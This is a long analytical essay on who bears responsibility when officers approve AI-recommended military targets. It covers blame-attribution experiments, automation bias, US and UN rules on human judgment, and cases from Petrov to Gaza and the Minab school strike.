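The indirect measure has not yet clearly shown whether a machine's recommendation affects people in the way an order does. In Salatino and colleagues' 2023 experiment, it didn't change with the amount of help from the software, although the cadets' own ratings fell by 25 points. The cadets may have kept their basic feeling of authorship while judging, on reflection, that the software shared the responsibility. Or the measure may not work well with machines. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that it tracked the sense of agency when two people acted together, but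 not when a person acted with a computer.

### How observers divide responsibility

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) studied how people judge someone who used a machine. They gave 746 people short stories about a driver whose car had an AI assistant. When active, the assistant only warned the driver, either by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel.

Participants rated the driver's and the assistant's responsibility from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the driver 28 points lower when the assistant was active than when it was inactive, and they rated the assistant 47 points higher. They still held the driver far more responsible than the assistant. When the driver avoided a crash, they held the two about equally responsible. It made no difference whether the warning came as a voice or a vibration, which suggests that people weren't simply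 mistaking a talking machine for a person. Participants also described the assistant as a tool when asked directly.

In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues described a similar warning system without AI, and this time found no significant sharing of responsibility between the driver and the device. The device's rating did not rise when it was active, so the label "AI" seems to affect how people judge the machine. It is less clear whether the label affects how they judge the human, because the driver's rating still fell by 17 points when the ordinary device was active, compared with 28 points for the AI. The smaller drop was not significant in the researchers' statistical model.

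These results suggest that a commander's superiors might excuse her a little if they heard that an AI had advised her. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In four studies, they asked people to imagine a human who processed bank loans in a team with either an AI or another human. An internal audit found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants used sliders to divide responsibility between the two. The table gives the average share, out of 100, that they assigned to the human they were judging.

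| Study | Participants | Who was judged | Partner an AI | Partner a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 across both versions | An employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | | An employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | 296 | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4, own team | 601 across both versions | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4, another team | | A person called Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |

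The human's share of responsibility was between 7 and about 14 points higher when the partner was an AI. (Nyilasy and colleagues give the largest gap as 14.17 points in their summary, but the averages in their text differ by 13.17.) People also assigned themselves more responsibility when their partner was an AI, even though they had reason to blame the machine. They still assigned themselves less than they assigned Jo.

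In the first study, people paired with an AI still gave it slightly more than half of the responsibility, but less than other participants gave a human colleague. Answers about the AI also varied more, which suggests that people agree less about how to share responsibility with a machine than with a person.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they assume that the human was the one free to question or overrule a decision. In the second study, participants rated the human as more autonomous when the partner was an AI, and those who saw a bigger difference in autonomy gave the human more responsibility. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the human's share of responsibility rose in that study. In the other studies, neither feeling that AI threatened their own worth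 nor believing that the AI had less of a mind accounted for people's answers.

The evidence that autonomy explains the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Nyilasy and colleagues never varied how much autonomy the human had, and participants rated autonomy only after they had divided the responsibility. Some may have decided that the human was responsible and then described the human's freedom to match. The researchers also didn't preregister the studies, so they hadn't publicly committed to their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Still, the same result appeared in all four studies, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. We don't know whether it would appear outside a bank.

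### Why the results can both be right

Faas and colleagues varied how much choice people had, while Nyilasy and colleagues varied who the partner was and left participants to guess how much choice the human had. Both results make sense if people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to have acted differently. An overseer with one button doesn't seem free, even to herself. When a story pairs a loan officer with an AI and gives no further details, readers assume the loan officer was free. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse if the story described the human as tightly constrained by procedure.

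The two teams also measured different things. Faas and colleagues asked people how responsible they were, and a higher rating didn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. Nyilasy and colleagues asked for the human's share of responsibility, so giving the human more meant giving the partner less. In an invented example, someone would rate both herself and a human colleague at 60, which makes her share 50 per cent. Beside an AI, she might rate herself at 50 and the AI at 30. She would then feel less responsible, but her share would rise to 50 out of 80, or about 63 per cent.

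The choice of comparison also explains why people held Longin's drivers less responsible and Nyilasy's bank employees more responsible. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had an active assistant with one who didn't, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. Any help may lead others to hold a person less responsible, and human help may do so more than a machine's.

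For an army that replaces analysts with software, the comparison with a human partner is more relevant. It suggests that a commander whose analyst is replaced will get a larger share of the blame, at least as long as others believe she was free to disagree with the software.

That belief may not last if the software does most of the work. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 young adults to judge a legal decision that had gone wrong because mitigating information was given too little weight. In one version, the AI only searched and organised documents. In another, it recommended a decision that the human reviewer could examine and reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

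On a scale from 1 to 7, the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.6 to 4.4 and then to 3.9 across these versions, while the AI's rose from 2.0 to 3.2 and then to 4.8. When the reviewer did little more than confirm the result, participants held the AI more responsible than the human. Liu and Li point out that as the AI did more, the human also had less authority and fewer opportunities to intervene, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered.

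*The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports an older finding that fits the same pattern. People hold the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. When the AI is autonomous, they put more responsibility on the other parties connected with it. These studies suggest that an officer who really can overrule the software will usually be seen as responsible, and will see himself that way. An officer whose approval is a formality will probably feel less responsible, and outsiders who know how little he could do may agree. An experiment that varied both the partner and the amount of choice would test this better than a comparison across drones, banks and courts.

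### From one session to a working life

Most of these participants were civilians who knew that nobody would suffer for their decisions. Nyilasy and colleagues' participants never worked with an AI. A volunteer loses nothing by accepting 59 per cent of the blame for an imaginary loan. A real loan officer, who might lose her job, might be much quicker to blame the software.

People seem to use machines to avoid moral discomfort when it pays. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, from the NYU Engelberg Center, describes an experiment in which participants divided money with another person and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave away significantly less. Participants were more likely to involve the AI if they thought it bore more of the responsibility, or if they had a stronger concern for others, perhaps because being openly selfish would have bothered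 them more. Some people may want such software because they expect to feel less responsible, whereas usually the software arrives first and people then feel less responsible.

It is also unclear whether ratings of felt responsibility predict conduct. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research in which people generally said they accepted responsibility when using a self-driving car. But their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong.

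A more basic limitation is that nobody in these experiments had to face a colleague or superior the next day. Faas and colleagues came closest by asking participants to explain their reasoning in writing after every decision. This may have kept participants thinking about their choices, and without it they might have started to feel less responsible sooner. But with a written form, nobody follows up on a weak answer or remembers it a month later. To test whether relations with other people matter, researchers could have some participants explain their decisions to someone who keeps questioning them and leave others alone with the machine.

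One longer study, *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an adviser in a realistic command-and-control exercise. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. At the end, each cadet considered a war in which saving more civilians meant losing more soldiers and more lives overall. They answered, received written advice from their adviser to minimise total deaths, and answered again. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and they answered a third time.

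The robot was as influential as the human. After the first piece of advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed their answers again after the opposite advice, and about half of the 30 ended up back at their original answers. Some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. This can't be ruled out because no group reconsidered the problem without advice.

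The cadets' explanations differed more between robot and human advisers than their decisions did. Several cadets with a robot doubted that it could understand morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody questioned whether a human adviser could reason morally, although one cadet called his adviser an idiot. The robot could therefore influence cadets about as much as a human could, even though some did not regard it as a moral adviser.

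Tossell and colleagues did not ask the cadets how responsible they felt. They also presented the dilemma only after the three months, so they can't tell whether working with a robot had changed the cadets' moral judgment. Three months with a human adviser didn't guarantee much of a relationship either, since one cadet could not remember who the adviser was.

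## Does a person in the loop decide, or only take the blame?

In the experiments, people mostly held someone responsible if she seemed free to have acted differently. Governments promise soldiers who work with machines this freedom, or something that sounds like it. Whether an officer has it depends on how many targets she receives in an hour and what she can see besides the software's score, and official rules don't specify most of this.

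### What the rules promise

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is one sentence in the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive requires human judgment about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and a commander can exercise that judgment before launch. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the requirement also covers weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so it can't mean that somebody must approve each attack. Even so, people often read it as a promise to keep a human in the loop. Annett and Giordano (2026), for example, write in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University, that the directive mandates human involvement in all operational engagements.

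The US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of judgment may differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. This makes some sense, since a ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to decide, while a bomber's planners may have days. But a commander would find it hard to violate such a loose standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who will determine it.

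The directive is firmer about procedure, requiring senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but a law reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of a waiver and explain it within 30 days.

All of this applies only to weapon systems. Software that only ranks targets for an officer therefore seems to fall outside the directive, even if she approves nearly everything on the list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The Senate's 2026 defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but according to NOTUS's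 *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill doesn't detail what that judgment would involve.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI. A week after President Trump signed it, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a hasty revision might limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

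International rules are vaguer still. The 2025 version of the "rolling text", a draft by a UN expert group, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The UN convention on certain conventional weapons has 128 member states, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). In November 2026 they met to decide whether to turn such language into a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding.

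Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account was that both countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. "Involved" is also much weaker than "control", since it covers an officer who clicks "approve" without looking.

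### When an approval is a decision

Devitt (2022), writing about civilian harm by human-AI military teams, sets much the same conditions for fair blame as the standard accounts, knowledge and control. For an officer who approves targets that software has recommended, they come down to five practical needs:

- **Time.** She needs long enough to look at the evidence, form a view and change her mind.
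- **Independent information.** If she sees only the score and the images the software selected, she can check little more than whether the software agrees with itself.
- **A real alternative.** She must be able to wait or ask for another look. Choosing between two targets on a list is not enough if the right answer may be to attack neither, and participants in the drone-oversight experiment felt less responsible when they could select only one action.
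- **Authority to refuse.** Her refusal has to stop the strike. If it merely sends the request to a more willing colleague, she has given an opinion.
- **Safety from reprisal.** Suppose refusing a good target brings a reprimand, while approving a bad one brings an inquiry that clears everyone. She will soon learn which mistake to make.

Each of these comes in degrees, and an officer may have four of them and lack the fifth. Independent information is probably the hardest to supply, because she needs more of it as the software does more. Devitt distinguishes several cognitive jobs that AI might take over in targeting. If it only perceives, labelling an object as a lorry, a person can check the label against the picture. If it "understands", combining thermal images, location and past movements to infer who is meeting in a house, she needs to know in which unusual cases that kind of inference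 fails. If it reasons through several hypotheses and sets its own sub-goals, somebody would have to audit the steps before vouching for the result, which is work that armies buy such software largely to spare people.

In a German demonstrator for the Future Combat Air System, a joint European fighter project, the operator sees a vehicle that the software has labelled as a Russian air-defence system, with a probability of 83 per cent. Red squares mark what the software has identified as its cannon and radar, and buttons let her review the label or investigate further. Checking every vehicle would lose most of the speed that justified the software, so she has to trust it for the vehicles she doesn't check. She also depends on a probability threshold that someone else chose, because vehicles that score below it may not appear as targets at all. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but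 hides more real dangers.

Meeting all five needs would not guarantee a good decision. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He remembers immediately telling his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

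Ramos had little time, but he knew the people reporting to him and could have held fire, so it makes sense to call this a decision. His sources may have been less independent of each other than they looked, since men who have heard that the enemy is near tend to see enemies. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have changed the outcome. It would have helped him most by giving him a reason to doubt. A score that only added a fourth source to the other three would have made matters worse.

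### A hundred recommendations

Suppose software recommends 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 6 of the wrong targets and mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the 90 sound ones, so she approves about 90 targets, 4 of them wrong. A colleague who approves everything lets all 10 wrong targets through. Both reviewers sign off on their approved targets in the same way, so a signature alone doesn't show whether the reviewer checked the target carefully.

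An inspector can't reliably tell the two apart by counting refusals. Someone who refused about one target in ten at random would match the careful reviewer's count and still let through 9 of the 10 wrong targets.

| Reviewer | Targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Sound targets refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each target | 89.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Approves everything | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Refuses at random | 89.5 | 9 | 9.5 |

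Careful review takes time. An officer needs 33 minutes to review 100 targets at 20 seconds each, roughly the pace some press reports of recent wars describe, and more than eight hours at five minutes each. If 100 targets arrive every hour, an army that wants five minutes for each needs at least nine officers. If it assigns only one, whoever made that staffing decision has limited how good the review can be, and the reviewer can do very little about it, even though her name will be on the approvals.

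Better software puts her under more pressure to stop refusing recommendations, whether or not her refusals do more good than harm. Suppose only 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong and she is as good at her job as before. In 1,000 recommendations, she will catch 6 of the 10 wrong ones and refuse about 50 sound ones. Her commander will see 56 refusals, nearly all of them mistaken, and may conclude that she is obstructing the unit. The commander might be right if the 50 lost targets included rocket crews about to fire, but the other six refusals will have prevented strikes on the wrong targets.

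### Do people check the machine?

The example assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of errors however rare they are. Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, gives reason to doubt this. People who watch a reliable system for a long time tend to check it less carefully.

Two earlier studies tested automation bias in security settings. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore move army recruits from the cautious group into the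 overconfident one. But the study measured people's knowledge rather than assigning it, so it can't show that teaching people more would make them more careful.

In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed participants images and asked them to judge whether each target was an enemy or a civilian. Participants then received a robot's assessment before deciding whether to kill. The assessments were random, yet participants reversed their judgment in most cases where the robot's assessment contradicted it, and their performance got substantially worse. Making the robot physically present rather than showing it on a screen had no effect, and making it more humanlike had only a modest one.

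The images were hard to read, and the participants couldn't look again or find out how often the robot was right. Giving weight to a second opinion is usually sensible when someone is unsure, so their choices don't necessarily show that they were gullible. The experiment shows that a human in the loop offers little protection when she has an opinion but no independent information. The participants weren't soldiers, and no one would ask them about their choices later.

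The later experiments with cadets and officers are consistent with this account but do not prove it. Human advisers swayed cadets about as much as a robot did, so part of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

It isn't clear how much training helps. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that neither training nor instructions to check the machine can reliably prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Requiring a second person's approval may therefore help less than it seems to. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, is more hopeful about armed forces, because they control their users' training and procedures far more closely than a company selling software to the public does. But she agrees that adding a human creates "a false sense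 of security" unless the job is designed so that the human can judge.

### Crumple zones and cooked apples

Suppose the officer with 20 seconds per target approves a strike on a family's house. An inquiry will find her name on the approval. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can take the moral and legal blame for a failure over which they had little control. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision.

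One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators acted on what they saw and made the accident worse, and much of the early blame fell on them. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

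The pilots and the plant operators did make mistakes, but the idea of a crumple zone is that operators take more than their share of the blame. After the Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was at fault, but arguably so were the people who designed a car that relied on her to brake after long stretches with nothing to do.

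It is uncertain how often blame falls on the operator in this way. Elish works from a few well-known accidents, which she chose because they illustrate the pattern. The experiments on blame have mixed results. People held a human more responsible if her partner was an AI, but less so if they knew she could do little more than confirm its result. So how much the operator is blamed may depend on whether the public finds out about the 20 seconds, and the army that set that pace also controls most of the evidence about it.

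Devitt focuses on the job rather than the inquiry. Armies tend to attribute wrongful killings to "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to cope with decisions in war. She adds "cooked" apples, good soldiers whom the army has put in situations where they cannot act well. The officer with 100 targets and half an hour is an example. Even if she is conscientious and well trained, it makes almost no difference, because the way information and decisions are arranged around her pushes her to comply with the software's assessment.

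Devitt thinks that human-AI teams could make targeting safer for civilians if armies designed the teams well. But she fears that society will punish operators to satisfy its wish for accountability, while those who create, deploy and maintain the systems answer for little. She expects some cooked apples to disengage from the work and others to feel that they took part in something terrible. Those in the second group may suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done or witnessed what they believe is wrong.

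Punishing an officer for a decision shaped by the conditions she was given also affects the people around her. On relational accounts of responsibility, being questioned helps people become responsible when they can learn from the exchange. If a superior asks this officer why she chose the house, she can truthfully say only that she saw a score of 0.87 and had 20 seconds. She could reasonably ask him why he gave her 20 seconds. If her rank prevents that, her colleagues will learn from her case to protect themselves with paperwork, and they may become less willing to voice doubts that an inquiry could later use against them.

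The reviewer still bears some responsibility, though. On her first day she may not know how bad the arrangement is, but by her hundredth she probably does, and she can then at least report that nobody could review targets properly at this pace. How much we can expect of her depends on whether anyone would listen and what she would risk by speaking up. Private Watt risked his life to report murders by soldiers in his unit, and an army shouldn't rely on people like him to correct its staffing.

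### Control before launch

If approval in the last 20 seconds is often a formality, one response is to give the reviewer more time. The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that control exercised before deployment can keep responsibility clear even with nobody in the loop.

An invented case shows why this is plausible. A commander plans to send a drone to attack tanks on its own in a stretch of open country between two and four in the morning. Tests have shown that it mistakes a tractor for a tank one time in fifty. Her staff spend two days finding out whether the farmers have left. She could use artillery instead, as her deputy urges, or do nothing. She launches the drone, and it destroys a tractor and kills the driver. Nobody approved that particular attack, but the commander clearly decided to accept the risk, and she is the person the driver's family should ask about it.

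The commander had time, independent information, real alternatives, authority to refuse, and perhaps a superior who wouldn't punish her for refusing. The officer in the loop had hardly any of these. They are the conditions that make an approval a decision, so only the commander made a decision. Yet the officer's system is the only one of the two that would meet a requirement for a human in the loop.

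Armed forces already accept this reasoning elsewhere. The officers who laid the Captor mines answered for where they put them. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots on US aircraft carriers, who stay responsible during a catapult launch even though the flight manual instructs them to "attempt to remain out of the loop". The flight computer sets the climb more reliably than a pilot can, and grabbing the stick makes a crash more likely. Kahn expects militaries to write rules that assign responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, as they do now for ships that run aground.

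War is much less predictable than a catapult launch, however. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he rejects them for close combat on the ground. A figure in a second-storey window could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire, and a child crouching by a road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. A commander can't settle such cases two days in advance. In the drone example, the driver may have come back at three in the morning for a tractor he couldn't afford to lose. The less predictable the place, the less a commander knows about what she is authorising, and the weaker the claim that she decided on a particular death.

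Wood's view holds up against this objection if it includes a rule that commanders must not launch a weapon where they can't roughly foresee what it will do. Devitt cites a similar legal argument that commanders should restrict the area and time in which a weapon operates, and add further controls or supervision where there are many civilians. Under the foresight rule, a commander is clearly responsible even for a reckless launch, because ignoring the rule is itself a decision. That is also the best reply to Sparrow's worry that nobody is responsible for what an unpredictable weapon does.

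*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024. This was probably the first time fully autonomous drones killed people. According to the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, AI identified the targets, and whoever launches such a swarm can expect it to kill everything in the area they have chosen. The person who chose the area can hardly deny responsibility for what happened there. Whether they chose well depends on what they knew about who else might be there, and their clear responsibility would not have protected a civilian in the area.

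Control before launch has one clear advantage for people's relations with one another, because planning takes long enough for a deputy to object and a lawyer to ask about the farmers. A stream of 20-second approvals leaves little time for such questioning. But planning may also concentrate the questioning in a small staff. The soldiers who launch the drone would have little to explain, and unless they also take part in planning, they might get little practice at explaining decisions before they become commanders.

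The commander's signature can become a formality too. She relies on others to test the drone, tell her its error rate and notice if that rate changes. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects. Four said the requirements for their projects weren't aligned with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample out of more than 300. But the Pentagon division that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. If nobody tracks how often the drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, a commander with two days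 to plan, like the officer with 20 seconds, has no way to find out whether the machine is wrong.

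## What has happened where armed forces use such systems?

Real cases are messier than hypothetical ones, which can be designed to suit an argument, and most of the people involved can't speak openly. In each case, it matters what the system did, who approved the action, who could have objected, and who later gave an account to whom.

The evidence varies in quality. An official inquiry can question everyone involved and read the logs, though an army investigating itself may be reluctant to find fault. Named witnesses risk their reputations if others contradict them. Anonymous sources may know more, but readers can't judge their motives or what they left out. Some widely repeated claims are only inferences, for example from the number of targets hit in a day.

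### Two officers who gave their names

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov chose not to alert his superiors. But Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction, though he was never sure that the alarm was false. No missiles arrived. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches.

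Petrov had advantages that an officer with 20 seconds per target lacks. He was an engineer who knew the system and thought the army had rushed it into service. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, which gave him a reason for doubt that didn't come from the computer. Colleagues who watched for launches by other means told him they had seen nothing. Under the rules, they were support staff and he was supposed to rely on the computer, but he considered their reports anyway. He also had only one alarm to assess.

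Petrov was not safe from reprisal, however. His superiors questioned him afterwards and reprimanded him for not keeping the log up to date. He replied that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. His case suggests that a person can refuse without being safe from reprisal, but an army would be unwise to count on it.

Petrov partly credited his civilian education for his decision not to report an attack, and thought that colleagues with purely military training would have reported one. This fits MacIntyre's view that a moral agent brings standards to her role from outside it. But this is Petrov's own explanation, given decades later, and nobody can know what another officer would have done. The events are better supported, because a general who had been his superior confirmed the outline in the 1990s.

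Distrusting machines is sometimes unwise. People celebrate Petrov because the alarm was false. If it had been real, his superiors would have lost several minutes of warning. He deserves credit mainly for having good reasons to doubt the alarm.

By contrast, Ramos, the Ranger platoon leader whose men fired on the wrong location in 2009, trusted his sources because they all seemed to agree. No AI was involved. His circumstances help explain his trust. His platoon had been fighting for 20 hours, had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and had already taken casualties. He could hear unease in his squad leaders' voices. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly cost another his eyesight.

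He gives the only account of the firefight and of how he took responsibility for it, but the account reflects badly on him, which makes it more credible. He is also arguing for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions, and his story supports only part of that argument. It shows that a person can immediately take responsibility for a mistake, but the mistake was a failure of the human judgment he defends.

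The wounded men were fellow Rangers, so Ramos could hardly have avoided the question of what he had done. Someone who kills strangers in another country may never meet anyone who asks that question on the victims' behalf.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The Israeli army used at least two systems to generate targets in Gaza. Habsora, or "the Gospel", recommended buildings. Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said in a 2023 interview that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that software of this kind produced 100 in a day.

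The evidence about Lavender is mostly anonymous. Six Israeli intelligence officers spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine*. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said the army had approved the system for general use after checking a sample of several hundred and finding it right about 90 per cent of the time. Officers then mainly checked that a target was a man, because the armed wings had no women in their ranks. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

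If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This inference doesn't show how many of them the army attacked.

The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal requirements. The Soufan Center (2026) also notes that Lavender technically requires an operator's review before a strike, but cites reporting from Gaza that people did only minimal checks.

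Both sides therefore agree that a person looked at each target, but disagree about how long she looked and whether she had any evidence besides the system's output. Logs could settle this, but the army has not published them. Six consistent witnesses are much stronger evidence than one, but they chose to talk to a journalist who was investigating the army, and an officer who spent an hour on every target would have had less reason to contact him.

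In principle, the officers could object by rejecting a target. But some described constant pressure from above to produce more targets, which would have made it hard to reject many. This resembles the pressure to produce bodies in Vietnam, although these officers also had a list of 37,000 names that they could use to satisfy their superiors quickly.

One officer welcomed the software because everyone around him had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." He may have been right that grief makes people bad judges of targets, but using Lavender also allowed the unit to carry on without discussing that grief. If it made killing easier for the people who approved it, it had the effect that Renic and Schwarz feared.

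The officers gave their account to a journalist who promised not to name them. The army can demand explanations quickly when it wants to. In April 2024 its drones killed seven workers of the aid group World Central Kitchen, most of them foreigners. Within days the army had investigated, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. Nobody has publicly linked that strike to Lavender, so the comparison is not evidence about the software's effects. It does suggest that officers are more likely to face questions when the victims' governments can demand answers.

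### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

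It is fairly clear that the United States hit the school by mistake. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that the military's first two assessments, completed within a week, indicated US responsibility. The intended target seems to have been an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base, and the intelligence on the site was out of date.

The most detailed account of how this happened comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which cites officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter, relays its findings. The newsletter's headline is misleading, because the findings it goes on to describe include several failures, most of which have little to do with AI:

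- US databases had listed the compound as military for years. But walls apparently separated the school from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.
- In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database.
- Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.
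- Staff had far less time than in earlier wars, because the military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir's Maven system reduced hours of work on target lists to minutes.

So at least one person did object, in a sense, seven years before the strike. The analyst couldn't know that nobody planning an attack would read the note. The planners didn't know about the analyst and so couldn't ask them questions.

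According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN about other warnings. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If they are right, the software prompted a check that officials skipped because they were in a hurry. These sources are also anonymous, but their claims are specific enough for an inquiry to confirm or refute.

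AI played a large part in the campaign. Air Force Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. A legal adviser who starts with a finished justification has a harder job than one whose colleagues still have to make the case to him, because he must find what is missing from the draft and has no human author to ask.

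It is much less clear what AI contributed to this particular strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, presents the sceptical view, drawing on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The main claims rest on quite different kinds of evidence:

| Claim about Minab | Who makes it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maven recommended the site as a target | Bloomberg, relayed by EconoTimes | Press report, second-hand |
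| Some staff expected Maven to flag the old intelligence, and it didn't | Bloomberg, relayed by Erfan | Press report on an unpublished inquiry |
| No evidence shows that the software was at fault | Palantir, quoted by Erfan | Named company defending its product |
| People were to blame, not AI | People who spoke to Albergotti | Anonymous testimony |
| A human made the final decision | The retired general David Petraeus, in EconoTimes | Named person stating a belief |

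All five claims could be true. Maven may have recommended a site because people had given it bad data, and a person may have approved the recommendation because she assumed Maven would have caught the problem. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. If some staff believed the software did find them, the company and those staff each thought someone else was checking.

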